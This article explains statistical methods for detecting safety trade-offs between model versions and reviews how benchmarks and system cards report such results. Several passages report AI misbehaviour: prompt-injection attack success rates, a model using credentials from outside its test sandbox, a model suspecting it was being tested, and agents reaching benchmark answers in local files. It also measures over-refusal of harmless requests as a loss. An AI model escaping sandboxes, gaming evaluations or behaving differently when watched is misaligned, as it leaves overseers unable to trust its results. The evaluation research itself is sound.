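When safety training makes a model worse, the harm is often concentrated in one kind of prompt, such as harmless requests that sound suspicious. Whether a developer notices depends on how they compare the old model with the new one. In the invented example below, training to improve a tail score changes a model's behaviour on 300 of a benchmark's 10,000 prompts. The model fails if it refuses a harmless request that sounds suspicious or gives a harmful answer to any other prompt.

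| Prompts | Number | Failure rate before | Failure rate after | Expected failures before | Expected failures after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 100 | 40% | 5% | 40 | 5 |
| Harmless lookalikes | 200 | 3% | 25% | 6 | 50 |
| All others | 9,700 | 2% | 2% | 194 | 194 |
| Total | 10,000 | 2.40% | 2.49% | 240 | 249 |

### Comparing means

The simplest check takes one pass-fail result per prompt from each model and compares the two failure rates. If the results are independent, the standard error of the difference is

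$$\sqrt{\frac{0.024 \times 0.976}{10{,}000} + \frac{0.0249 \times 0.9751}{10{,}000}} \approx 0.0022$$

or 0.22 percentage points. The expected difference of 0.09 points is only 0.4 standard errors, so the mean shows nothing. A developer would need about 460,000 prompts of the same mix to detect it reliably, and would then learn only that failures had risen slightly. The 35 severe failures avoided and the 44 extra refusals nearly cancel.

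The mix of prompts determines how nearly the two changes cancel. Each group moves the mean by its change multiplied by its share of the benchmark, which here gives $-35 \times 0.01 + 22 \times 0.02 = 0.09$ points. With 159 lookalikes instead of 200, the mean would stay almost exactly the same. With 1,000 lookalikes and 800 fewer ordinary prompts, the mean would rise by 1.85 points, or about seven standard errors.

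Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*, analyse this effect for easy and hard questions. They place each question on a difficulty scale from 0 to 1, based on which models get it right. If $\Delta(z)$ is the difference between two models at difficulty $z$, a benchmark of $n$ questions measures

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \Delta(z_i)$$

Two models that differ only on hard questions therefore look alike on a mostly easy benchmark. Sun and colleagues also prove that a change affecting only a range of difficulty where the benchmark has no questions can go undetected, however many times the models answer the existing questions. Eight of the 25 capability benchmarks they examined had no questions across at least a tenth of the difficulty scale in a single stretch. None of the 25 was about safety. Difficulty alone would be a poor guide to a safety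 benchmark's coverage, because harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones differ in kind from other prompts.

Testers sometimes change the mix of questions on purpose. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026) studies quantization, which stores a model's numbers less precisely to make it cheaper to run. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues recommend removing questions whose results are unlikely to change. When a Llama model answered 12,032 knowledge questions ten times each, the result never varied on 5,604 of them. Leaving those questions out nearly halved the benchmark but kept more than 85% of the changes that quantization caused.

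Trimming makes sense for quantization, which mostly affects answers that were already uncertain, but it could be badly misleading after safety training. In the example, trimming would remove about 147 of the 200 lookalikes, because the old model would handle them correctly ten times out of ten, but it would keep nearly all the severe prompts. On the trimmed benchmark, the failure rate would fall from 4.0% to 2.8%, a drop of about two standard errors, and the new model would look clearly better.

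### Comparing whole distributions

Comparing distributions can distinguish a few large changes from many small ones, but only if answers have graded harm scores or each prompt has a failure probability estimated from repeated answers.

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic is the largest gap between two cumulative distributions:

$$D = \max_x \left| F_{\text{old}}(x) - F_{\text{new}}(x) \right|$$

In the example, 99% of prompts had a failure probability of at most 3% before training and 97% did afterwards, so $D = 0.02$. For two independent samples of 10,000, the usual 5% threshold is about 0.019, so the test only just detects the change. This assumes that each prompt's failure probability is known exactly. If it is estimated from ten answers per prompt, random variation makes the two distributions more alike and reduces the underlying gap to about 0.008. The gap can never exceed the share of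 prompts that changed, here 3%, no matter how much they changed.

The Wasserstein distance also accounts for the size of the changes. It sorts each model's failure probabilities, matches them by rank and averages the absolute differences. Here it is 0.39 points, more than four times the difference in means, but the true average change per prompt is 0.79 points. Matching by rank understates this change because it pairs a severe prompt that used to fail 40% of the time with a lookalike that now fails 25% of the time.

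Richter, He and colleagues (2024), in *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, developed a distribution test for monitoring a model after updates. A classifier scores the old and new models' answers for toxicity, and the test works like a series of bets that the two models differ. The stake starts at 1. A small neural network learns from earlier batches a function $\phi$ that tends to be higher for the old model's scores than for the new one's. Each new pair of scores, $b$ from the old model and $b'$ from the new one, multiplies the stake by

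$$\frac{1 + \phi(b) - \phi(b')}{e^{\epsilon}}$$

where $\epsilon$ is the difference the tester is willing to tolerate. If the real difference is within that tolerance, the chance that the stake ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. Testers can therefore stop as soon as it reaches 20, and checking after every batch doesn't cause extra false alarms.

Richter and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B to remove its safety training and saved ten versions during the process. With 2,000 samples, the test detected even the least changed versions almost 80% of the time. It also detected a rise in toxicity in models trained on unrelated tasks, one of which became more toxic than a version deliberately tuned to refuse less.

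Richter and colleagues acknowledge that the test isn't designed for isolated changes such as backdoors. It would very probably miss the change in the example too. With pass-fail scores, the distance between the two models would be less than 0.0009, well below 0.0038, the lowest non-zero tolerance in the study. With a tolerance of zero, the test could in principle detect such a small difference, but it would need hundreds of thousands of prompts.

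No distribution test can detect failures that only move between prompts. If the failure rate falls from 40% to 5% on 100 prompts and rises from 5% to 40% on 100 others, the histogram of failure probabilities doesn't change. Both distances are then zero, even if the old failures were mild insults, the new ones are instructions for explosives, and the judge records both simply as failures.

### Stochastic dominance and CVaR at every level

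Two distributions can differ without either being better. Stochastic dominance is a strict standard for saying that one is. Under first-order dominance, model $A$'s harm quantile is no higher than model $B$'s at any level. Second-order dominance is less demanding. For harm scores, where lower is better, it requires

$$\mathbb{E}[\max(A - c, 0)] \le \mathbb{E}[\max(B - c, 0)] \quad \text{for every threshold } c$$

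*Relaxation of stochastic dominance constraints via optimal mass transport* (2025) calls this version the increasing convex order. If it holds, $A$ is the better choice for anyone who dislikes harm and minds each extra unit at least as much as the one before.

This is the same as requiring $A$ to have a CVaR no higher than $B$'s at every level. The variational formula defines CVaR as the minimum over $c$ of $c + \mathbb{E}[\max(X - c, 0)]/(1-\alpha)$. If $A$'s average excess is no higher at any $c$, neither is this minimum at any $\alpha$. The reverse follows from

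$$\mathbb{E}[\max(X - c, 0)] = \max_{0 \le \alpha \le 1} (1-\alpha)\big(\text{CVaR}_\alpha(X) - c\big)$$

where the right-hand side counts as zero at $\alpha = 1$. A CVaR that is no higher at any level therefore implies an average excess that is no higher at any threshold.

A single CVaR value is only one point on this curve, and two models' curves can cross. The table gives the CVaR of the per-prompt failure probabilities in the example.

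| Average over | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Worst 1% of prompts (CVaR99) | 40.0% | 25.0% |
| Worst 2% (CVaR98) | 21.5% | 25.0% |
| Worst 5% (CVaR95) | 10.0% | 11.8% |
| Worst 10% (CVaR90) | 6.0% | 6.9% |
| All prompts (mean) | 2.40% | 2.49% |

The curves cross at about the worst 1.7%, so neither model dominates. A developer who reports only CVaR99 can show a large improvement, even though CVaR95 shows a loss.

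This calculation counts a refusal as no less serious than a severe harmful answer. If the severe failure counted ten times as much, the new model would dominate at every level, even though it refuses eight times as often as the old model on harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. Dominance would then show that the trade was worth making under that weighting, but the extra refusals would still be a loss.

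Nitsure, Mroueh and colleagues (2023) largely began the use of dominance tests for language models in *Risk Aware Benchmarking of Large Language Models*. They scored each answer from 12 models by combining eight automatic measures of how well it followed instructions. Google's Flan-T5 ranked close to last by dominance but sixth by mean win rate, which counts how often a model beats the others and ignores the margin. In a separate toxicity test of five models, first- and second-order dominance gave mostly the same ranking.

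Exact dominance is hard to establish from a finite sample, so Nitsure and colleagues measure how badly two models violate it. Let $C(s)$ be the total harm in the worst share $s$ of outcomes, divided by the number of all outcomes. The violation ratio for the claim that the old model dominates the new one is

$$\frac{\int_0^1 \max\big(C_{\text{old}}(s) - C_{\text{new}}(s),\, 0\big)^2\, ds}{\int_0^1 \big(C_{\text{old}}(s) - C_{\text{new}}(s)\big)^2\, ds}$$

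In the example, the ratio is 0.016, well below the smallest tolerance they tried, 0.08, so the relaxed criterion would favour the old model even though the new one is much safer on the worst 1% of prompts. Over most of the range of $s$, the curves differ only by the small gap in means, and this gap dominates the integral. Relaxed dominance can therefore lose much of the sensitivity to the tail that makes the exact version attractive.

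Later work has extended dominance to several outcomes at once, which would let testers keep harm and refusals separate. *Tractable Relaxations of Multivariate Stochastic Dominance via Optimal Transport and CVaR* (2026) reduces one version of this check to a CVaR calculation. It includes an example about service performance, but language-model testers don't seem to have adopted the method yet.

### Comparing results prompt by prompt

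Because both models normally answer the same prompts, testers can also compare them one prompt at a time. McNemar's test (1947) uses only the prompts on which the results differ. Let $b$ be the number that went from pass to fail and $c$ the number that went from fail to pass. If the models are equally good overall, each change is equally likely to go either way, so $b$ behaves like the number of heads in $b + c$ fair coin tosses.

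Pairing often makes a comparison of means much more precise, which is why *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends it. Wang reports that without pairing, two models' scores on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, have to differ by about 11 points before the difference is statistically significant. Pairing reduces this to 8 points, and pairing and averaging many answers per problem together reduce it to between 2 and 4.

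Pairing the two models' results by prompt doesn't help in the example if each model answers each prompt once. About 242 prompts would go from pass to fail and 233 from fail to pass. The difference of nine is again about 0.4 standard errors. Pairing removes variation that the two models share, but most failures here are random and occur on prompts that fail 2% of the time.

McNemar's test also misses changes that cancel out. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) describes a compressed model that answered 198 questions. Compared with the original model, 34 answers went from right to wrong and 34 from wrong to right. The p-value, the probability of a result at least this extreme if neither model were better, was 1.0. That was correct for overall accuracy, which was unchanged, but about a third of the individual results had changed. Across 1,707 comparisons in public records,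 145 showed identical accuracy, and in 128 of those some individual results had changed.

*Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* (2026), which follows changes as developers revise a prompt, therefore reports churn, the total number of changed results, alongside the net difference. Churn also needs a baseline. Kübler and colleagues found that 1.3% to 2.8% of results changed when they reran an unmodified model or served it with different hardware or software, even at temperature 0. In the example, two runs of the old model would differ on about 440 prompts, and a run of each model would differ on about 474. One comparison of each kind is too noisy to distinguish these two levels of churn.

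Running each model twice works much better. Testers can compare the models' first runs, then their second runs, and look at the prompts whose result changed both times. If no prompt's failure probability has changed, the second change is as likely to reverse the first as to repeat it. In the example, about 34 prompts would change in the same direction twice and about 12 in opposite directions. A split at least that uneven would occur by chance about once in 1,000 tests.

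This paired test also detects failures that only move between prompts. In the exchange that left the histogram unchanged, with all other prompts at 2%, the expected split is about 37 to 12. The test shows a real change, but not whether it was for the worse or which prompts account for it.

Identifying individual prompts takes far more data. *What Aggregate Scores Miss* (2026) samples repeated answers to each item to measure what commercial model updates break. To identify a particular lookalike reliably among 10,000 prompts, testers would need about 135 answers per prompt from each model, or 2.7 million in total, if they correct for the number of tests. Warning signs that required less testing would help, but *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) found none that worked everywhere.

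### Slices chosen in advance

If testers have already labelled the lookalike prompts, they need only one answer per prompt from each model to detect the trade-off. Refusals on these 200 prompts, a fiftieth of the benchmark, rise from 6 to 50. The increase is 22 percentage points with a standard error of 3.3, which puts it 6.7 standard errors above zero.

The calculation assumes 200 independent prompts. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) builds many versions of each safety prompt from one original, so it computes confidence intervals by resampling whole families of prompts, not single prompts. If the lookalikes were ten versions of each of 20 originals, and all versions of an original always gave the same result, the test would have only 20 independent results per model, and the difference would be about 2.1 standard errors.

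Testers who examine many slices will also find some differences by chance. With 20 independent slices and a 5% threshold, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, so a difference on any of the 20 slices is significant only if its p-value is below 0.0025. Holm's method, which is slightly less strict, compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/20, the next with 0.05/19 and so on, and stops at the first one that is too large. The number of tests also grows quickly with the number of models, since six models make 15 pairs. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) combines pairing with a correction for multiple tests.

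The loss in the example is large enough to remain significant after correcting for a million slices. A rise in refusals from 3% to 8% would be about 2.2 standard errors, which is significant for a single planned test but not after correcting for 20 slices.

Kübler and colleagues include a test for damage to a single task. It finds the task whose score dropped most relative to its standard error, then simulates how large the biggest such drop would be if nothing had changed. For an 8-bit version of Llama 3.1 8B, this test gave a p-value of 0.014, while the test on all questions together gave 0.21, as one would expect from damage to one task. The evidence is fairly weak, however, because they ran three tests on each of six compressed versions of this model.

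Slices chosen after seeing the results can be much more misleading. Suppose someone selects the 240 prompts on which the old model failed and runs the same model on them again. It would fail on only about 20 of them, an apparent improvement of 92% even though the model hasn't changed. Most of the original failures happened by chance, and such failures rarely recur on the same prompts.

Grouping prompts by topic doesn't prevent this if the topic is chosen after seeing the results. Suppose an old and a new model both have a true failure rate of 2.4% in each of 50 topics, with 200 prompts per topic. In the topic where the new model compares worst, it will seem about 3.4 points worse by chance. That difference is 2.2 standard errors, which would look statistically significant if the other 49 topics weren't reported.

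Searching the results for patterns is still useful if testers check what they find on new data. *StepCOPS* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2026) does this for tail scores. It uses 4,000 prompts to propose a minimum quality level for each of 24 model configurations, then uses 2,500 new prompts to test, with Holm's correction, whether fewer than 10% of answers fall below that level. Reusing the first set of prompts would have favoured whichever configuration had scored well on them by chance. The level for the selected configuration was valid in 96.4% of 500 trials, against a target of 95%.

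### Showing that nothing got much worse

Failing to find a loss doesn't show that there was none. As *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) explains, a non-significant difference may simply mean that the test had too little data. A non-inferiority test puts the burden of proof on the developer. Before the test, the developer sets a margin $m$, the largest loss they would accept. The model passes if the upper confidence limit for the loss is below that margin. With $d$ for the measured increase in failures and a 5% error rate, the condition is

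$$d + 1.645 \times \text{SE} < m$$

For the benchmark as a whole, the upper limit in the example is $0.09 + 1.645 \times 0.22 = 0.45$ points, so the new model passes a non-inferiority test with a margin of 0.5 points. On the lookalikes, the upper limit is about 27 points, so the new model fails with any sensible margin. A non-inferiority test on the mean misses the same changes that the mean itself misses.

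Limiting the share of prompts that get much worse doesn't necessarily help either. Entesari and Fazlyab allowed up to 5% of safety examples to deteriorate beyond a threshold during training. The new model would pass a similar 5% limit on this benchmark, because the lookalikes are only 2% of the prompts.

Testing each slice requires enough prompts in every one. For an 80% chance of passing when the failure rate $p$ hasn't changed, each model has to answer about

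$$n = \frac{(1.645 + 0.84)^2 \times 2p(1-p)}{m^2}$$

prompts. With a 3% refusal rate and a margin of 2 points, that is about 900. The 200 lookalikes would support a margin of only about 4.2 points. Singh uses the same kind of formula for equivalence tests, which have to rule out a change in either direction. For those, it gives only about a 60% chance of passing, so the sample sizes in that paper are too small for the stated 80%.

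Requiring a model to pass on every slice needs no correction for multiple tests, because a model that is worse by more than the margin on any slice has at most a 5% chance of passing that slice, and so at most a 5% chance of passing them all. But good models will often fail. With 20 independent slices and an 80% chance of passing each, an unchanged model would pass all of them only about 1% of the time.

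The margin is meaningful only if the developer sets it before seeing the results. Otherwise they can look at the upper limit of 0.45 and choose a margin of 0.5. *What to make of non-inferiority and equivalence testing with a post-specified margin?* (2018) cites European drug regulators, who advise putting the margin in the trial protocol for this reason. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) calculates margins from its data, but uses them only to state which effects the data rule out. This is honest and more informative than reporting that a difference was not significant.

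### Losses outside the benchmark

All of these checks would approve the new model if the benchmark didn't contain the 200 lookalikes. Expected failures on the remaining 9,800 prompts would fall from 234 to 199. No prompt would have a higher failure probability under the new model, so it would dominate the old one at every level, and a slice test could only find an improvement. The benchmark data would be the same whether or not the model had started refusing harmless lookalikes, so no calculation on those data could detect the refusals.

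*A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) gives a real example of such a gap. Llama-3.1-8B gave no unsafe answers to 75 harmful requests in English, which on its own would support an upper limit of about 3.9% on its failure rate. When the same requests were in Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba or Tagalog, 35 of 375 answers (9.3%) were unsafe. The 375 results aren't fully independent, because they come from the same 75 requests, but each language had between five and eight unsafe answers. An English-only benchmark can't detect this problem or show whether an update has made it worse.

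Adding prompts to a benchmark can close gaps, but only those someone has already thought of. *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026) regularly extends a safety benchmark with new kinds of harm, such as the theft of model weights and autonomous cyberattacks.

Held-out prompts, which developers can't see or train on, show whether an improvement extends beyond the wording they tuned for. But if those prompts come from the same collection as the ones developers tuned on, they will leave out the same behaviour. A different team using prompts from other sources is more likely to cover it.

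Judge models can also miss harms. Shihab and colleagues' statistical guarantee covers only the scores of their five original judges, so they compared those judges with two held-out ones. This comparison would not detect a harm that all seven miss.

In an audit, a person or another model can go beyond a fixed list of prompts by exploring how the tested model behaves and following up on suspicious answers. *When No Benchmark Exists* (2026) proposes ways to check whether an automated audit is trustworthy. The audit's scores should change when the tested model is known to be less safe, depend mainly on that model and not on the auditor or judge, and stay stable when someone repeats the audit.

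An audit usually can't show how common a problem is, because the auditor was looking for problems. But if the audit finds that the new model refuses ordinary questions about cleaning products, testers can write 200 new questions of that kind and give them to both models. A loss as large as the one in the example would then be obvious even if each model answered each question only once.

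## What published benchmarks and model reports disclose

Outsiders can check for trade-offs only in published results. Most of these come from benchmark papers and from system cards, the reports that AI companies release with new models.

### A review of 210 benchmarks

Cheng Yu and four colleagues reviewed 210 safety benchmarks for *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*. They searched preprints and the main conferences on machine learning, language processing and fairness for papers that mentioned a benchmark along with a term such as safety, bias or privacy. They read the abstracts and kept papers that introduced a safety benchmark. After 160 benchmarks, they found no new kinds of practice in further batches of 10 to 15, and they stopped at 210. One author coded each benchmark and another checked the coding.

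| Practice | Benchmarks | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Acknowledge uncertainty | 198 | 94% |
| Use fixed, predefined data | 186 | 89% |
| Rely mainly or only on pass-fail proportions | 166 | 79% |
| Test single exchanges, not conversations | 143 | 68% |
| State which risks they leave out | 72 | 34% |
| Distinguish levels of severity | 36 | 17% |
| Give a principled reason for those levels | 14 | 7% |

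Stopping when nothing new turns up is a good way to find every common practice, but it doesn't produce a random sample, so the percentages may not hold for safety benchmarks in general.

The 94% figure offers limited reassurance, because most of these papers acknowledge uncertainty only in a disclaimer. The rest usually measure how well their judges agree. Some give confidence intervals, but few run the test several times or reword the prompts, so readers can rarely calculate a score for repeated attempts.

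### From a benchmark rate to a rate in use

Yu and colleagues also convert a benchmark result into a rough estimate of risk in use by multiplying the share of harmful requests that a model doesn't refuse by how common such requests are. The refusal rates come from AIR-BENCH 2024 and the request frequencies from WildChat, a collection of about a million real chatbot conversations. The table applies their method to two of the models.

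| Category | Share of real requests | Claude 3 Opus refuses | Llama 3 8B refuses | Opus, not refused per 100,000 requests | Llama, not refused per 100,000 requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 0.05% | 97.8% | 90.0% | 1 | 5 |
| Hate and toxicity | 0.14% | 91.0% | 82.2% | 13 | 25 |
| Sexual content | 5.93% | 68.8% | 80.2% | 1,850 | 1,174 |
| Violence and extremism | 0.79% | 82.8% | 79.3% | 136 | 164 |
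| Total | | | | 2,000 | 1,368 |

Claude 3 Opus refuses more in three of the four categories and over the whole benchmark (84.4% against 70.9%), but its expected total is 46% higher because sexual content is by far the most common category. According to the paper, this conversion preserves the ranking of models, but that is true only within a single category.

Weighting by frequency makes the result depend even less on the tail. Self-harm contributes less than 0.1% of the total for Claude 3 Opus, although one bad answer about self-harm could matter more than hundreds of explicit stories. Yu and colleagues therefore add severity in a second example, which estimates what copyright violations would cost a chatbot service with 1,000 daily users. They multiply five numbers:

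- GPT-4 Turbo gave in to 0.6% of adversarial requests for copyrighted text in one benchmark.
- About 1% of real requests are adversarial.
- There is about one US copyright lawsuit for every 500 takedown notices.
- The service receives 3.65 million requests a year.
- A typical court award is $31,591.

They get an expected cost of about $10,000 a year after rounding, or about $13,000 without it. They present this as an illustration, and some of the inputs are very rough. Rights holders send takedown notices about material they have found online, but usually only the user sees a chatbot's answer, so probably far fewer than one violation in 500 leads to a lawsuit.

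The award figure of $31,591 is the middle of the awards on a logarithmic scale, but an expected cost requires their mean. This problem is common with tail risks. By the paper's figures, an award one standard deviation above the middle is almost ten times as large. If awards follow a bell curve on the logarithmic scale, their mean is about 13 times that middle value, and the expected cost rises to about $165,000 a year, most of it from rare, very large awards.

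### How a benchmark can mislead its users

McGregor, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes*, list 57 ways a benchmark could lead someone to a wrong decision about a model, and 196 countermeasures. They rate how severe each problem is and how much each countermeasure helps. For example, developers who can run a test as often as they like can tune a model to it. McGregor, Lu and colleagues rate the severity of this problem at 0.8 out of 1 and estimate that AILuminate makes it 70% less likely by restricting such runs, so AILuminate earns 0.56 points (0.8 × 0.7).

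MLCommons keeps AILuminate's judge private because a developer with access to it could build it into a product and block every answer that the judge would fail. The product would then get a perfect score even if it still gave harmful answers that the judge misses.

McGregor and colleagues scored 26 benchmarks from 0 to 100 on five dimensions, and they report both the mean and the lowest of the five. AILuminate came first, with a mean of 74 and a low of 51 for comprehensiveness. BBQ, a test for social bias, has a mean of 49 but scores 0 for longevity (how well a benchmark stays useful over time). The scores are expert judgements, and when five of the researchers rated BBQ separately, they agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.53, where 1 is perfect agreement). At least one of the researchers is also an author of AILuminate.

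AILuminate's published grade depends only on the overall percentage of violations. It doesn't show which category was worst, what happens on repeated attempts, how uncertain the result is, or how often the model refuses harmless requests.

Keeping benchmark prompts private makes them harder to train on, but it also prevents outsiders from checking for trade-offs. As a compromise, developers could publish the result for every prompt, with a number and a category in place of the text. Readers could then compare two models prompt by prompt without seeing the prompts.

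### System cards

System cards usually contain more detail, but their formats differ between companies and change over time. OpenAI's December 2024 card for o1 listed the share of harmful requests that the model answered safely beside the share of harmless requests that it answered. It also included a tail score, which measured the model's safety against the 10% of attack methods that worked best on each prompt.

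Google's November 2025 model card for Gemini 3 Pro also covered unjustified refusals, but it gave the automated safety results as changes from Gemini 2.5 Pro. Readers can't work out how often the model fails, because a fall of two points could mean that the violation rate dropped from 3% to 1% or from 40% to 38%.

Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.5, also from November 2025, broke down prompt injection results by number of attempts. Prompt injections are instructions hidden in material that an AI agent reads. With reasoning mode on, attackers succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with 100. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, the figures would be 38% for ten attempts and 99% for 100. The model must therefore resist some attacks much more consistently than others.

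Anthropic's 2026 cards compare over-refusal with harm in words as well as numbers. In tests of cybersecurity requests to its coding tool, Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6, but also refused more harmless ones. It found that Claude Mythos 5.1, by contrast, rarely refused harmless requests about sensitive topics, but gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models. A reader who saw only one of the two measures would have thought each model was simply better or simply worse.

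Anthropic says that Claude Mythos 5 had the best result yet on a prompt-injection benchmark from Gray Swan, a security company. That shows how the model ranks against others, but the lowest attack success rate so far could still be high after 100 attempts.

Anthropic tested Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, in more than 1,800 scenarios inside a deliberately weakened sandbox (a closed test environment). Most of the tasks could be solved only by escaping it. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), the model used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Opus 5.5 and 21% for Mythos 5.1. With 1,800 independent scenarios, the standard error of the 3.1% is about 0.4 points, so the improvement over Mythos 5.1 is clear but the difference from Opus 5.5 could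 easily be chance.

Mythos 5.2 said more often than earlier Claude models did that it suspected it was being tested. Anthropic acknowledges that this makes the model's behaviour in real use harder to predict, and a statistical interval would not cover that uncertainty.

The public version of the same model, Fable 5.2, has filters that block risky requests about cybersecurity and biology. Help Net Security reports about 55% fewer blocks than with Fable 5.1. This could mean fewer false alarms, more missed attacks or both. Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before, but readers need the rate of missed attacks to judge that.

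Blocked requests also complicate independent tests, because an older model answers them. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, describes how two testing firms handled this with Fable 5. Artificial Analysis found that the older model answered about 8% of the tasks in its index, and counted those answers as part of Fable's score. Vals AI published two scores, one that included the older model's answers and one that counted every refusal as a failure. If the older model answers 8% of a test's tasks, the choice of scoring method could change the score by up to eight points.

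Readers also need to know what result would have changed the company's decision. In Anthropic's biology tests for Mythos 5.2, none of the expert teams' plans has been rated above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, which is a kind of worst-case score. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agrees with the company that the model did not cross its next biology threshold, but asks how much higher the rating would have had to be to cross it.

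### The Princeton reliability study

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, ranging from GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The models worked as agents on 165 research and file-handling tasks from the GAIA benchmark and 26 airline customer-service tasks from *τ-bench*. The team left out 24 other airline tasks because they contained errors. Each agent attempted every task five times. The study uses twelve metrics, grouped into four dimensions.

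| Dimension | What the metrics measure |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs have the same outcome, the same kinds of action, the same order of actions and similar costs |
| Robustness | How well performance holds up when tools fail, data formats change or someone rewords the instructions |
| Predictability | Whether the agent's confidence matches its success rate, whether it is more confident when it succeeds, and a proper score that combines the two |
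| Safety | How often the agent violates a rule, and how severe the violations are |

A language model judges the violations. Low severity counts as 0.25, medium as 0.5 and high as 1, and only the worst violation in each task counts. The safety score is

$$1 - P(\text{violation}) \times \mathbb{E}[\text{severity} \mid \text{violation}]$$

Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of the overall reliability score, which averages the other three dimensions. They do so because violations are a tail phenomenon, and an average could hide an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and does catastrophic harm the other 1%. The results in Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* support this decision. The agent with the lowest safety score, 0.77, broke a rule in about a third of its tasks, yet including safety would have raised its overall reliability from 0.69 to 0.71. Every other agent's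 score would have risen too.

But the safety score is an average, so the agent in the team's example would score 0.99, the same as one that commits a minor violation in 4% of its tasks. The study's separate counts of low, medium and high-severity violations are more useful for telling such agents apart, but they come from only 130 attempts (26 tasks with five runs each). An agent with no severe violations in those attempts could still have a true rate of up to about 2.3% by the rule of three, or higher if runs of the same task tend to fail together.

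The main finding is that reliability improved much less than accuracy over 24 months of model releases. Accuracy rose steadily, while overall reliability improved moderately on the customer-service tasks and barely on GAIA.

The way the team measures consistency may explain part of this gap. If an agent succeeds on a share $p$ of its attempts at a task, its outcome consistency is $(2p - 1)^2$. An agent that fails all five attempts scores a perfect 1. If a new version succeeds on three of the five, its consistency drops to 0.04, although most users would prefer it. Many agents also started with high robustness scores, which left little room to improve. The finding is still a good reason not to infer reliability from accuracy, but the two rates of progress aren't directly comparable.

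The tracker also discloses mistakes. An earlier consistency formula scored any task without five identical outcomes as 0, so an agent that succeeded four times out of five got 0 instead of 0.36. Four readers pointed this out. The team also found that agents could reach the GAIA answers in a local file or on websites, and blocked access to both.

NIST's draft guidance on benchmarks describes measuring worst-case behaviour as an emerging practice. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (March 2026) asks NIST to recommend that testers report worst-case outcomes and the distribution of failure severity along with the average. It also asks for the variation between runs of each task, and for transcripts of what agents did, because a final score can't show that an agent charged the wrong amount along the way.

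### One headline number or several

A single headline score makes models easy for buyers to compare, but if one model is better on some kinds of harm and worse on others, their ranking depends on how much each kind counts. Claude 3 Opus beats Llama 3 8B on AIR-BENCH's overall refusal rate but loses when the kinds of harm are weighted according to real requests. A single score can rank such models only because someone has already chosen the weights, and most readers will never see that choice.

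Publishing a single number also gives developers less opportunity to pick favourable results. With enough measures, even an unchanged model will look better on some by chance, so a developer who publishes several should list them in advance and report them all. Similarly, researchers running drug trials name one primary outcome before the trial and report the others as secondary.

Developers can manipulate a single number too, by choosing the mix of prompts or tuning a model to the score. Rabanser and colleagues warn that developers can also game reliability metrics. But several measures that trade off against each other, such as harm and over-refusal, are harder to game together.

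Reporting several numbers is most useful when failures differ greatly in severity. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) describes this as common for AI agents, with most failures harmless and a few catastrophic. But a long report can make it easy to miss one bad result among dozens of good ones. A short, fixed table with one primary measure avoids most of the problems of both a single score and a long report.

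### A report table that readers can check

The example table below uses the invented model update from the discussion of statistical checks. The update reduced failures on 100 severe requests and increased refusals of 200 harmless lookalikes. The severity row assumes harm scores of 1 for a harmful answer to a severe request, 0.25 for any other harmful answer and 0 for a refusal. The row for ten tries requires ten answers to each severe request, and the other rows require one answer per prompt.

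| Measure | Prompts | Old model | New model | Change (90% interval) | Largest acceptable rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All failures (primary measure) | 10,000 | 2.40% | 2.49% | +0.09 points (−0.27 to +0.45) | 0.5 points |
| Average harm of the worst 1% of answers | 10,000 | 0.55 | 0.29 | −0.26 (−0.33 to −0.20) | 0.05 |
| Failures on severe requests | 100 | 40% | 5% | −35 points (−44 to −26) | 5 points |
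| Severe requests with a failure in ten tries | 100 | 99% | 40% | −59 points (−67 to −51) | 5 points |
| Refusals of harmless lookalikes | 200 | 3% | 25% | +22 points (+17 to +27) | 5 points |

Each limit in the last column is the margin for that row's non-inferiority test. The new model passes the first four rows, where the top of the interval is below the limit, and clearly fails the last. Even though it passes the fourth row, someone who tries each severe request ten times would still get a harmful answer to 40% of them.

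A note under the table should include the judge's name, its error rate on a human-checked sample, and the temperature and any other settings that affect the answers. Publishing the result for every prompt would also let readers check scores on subsets that the developer didn't choose.
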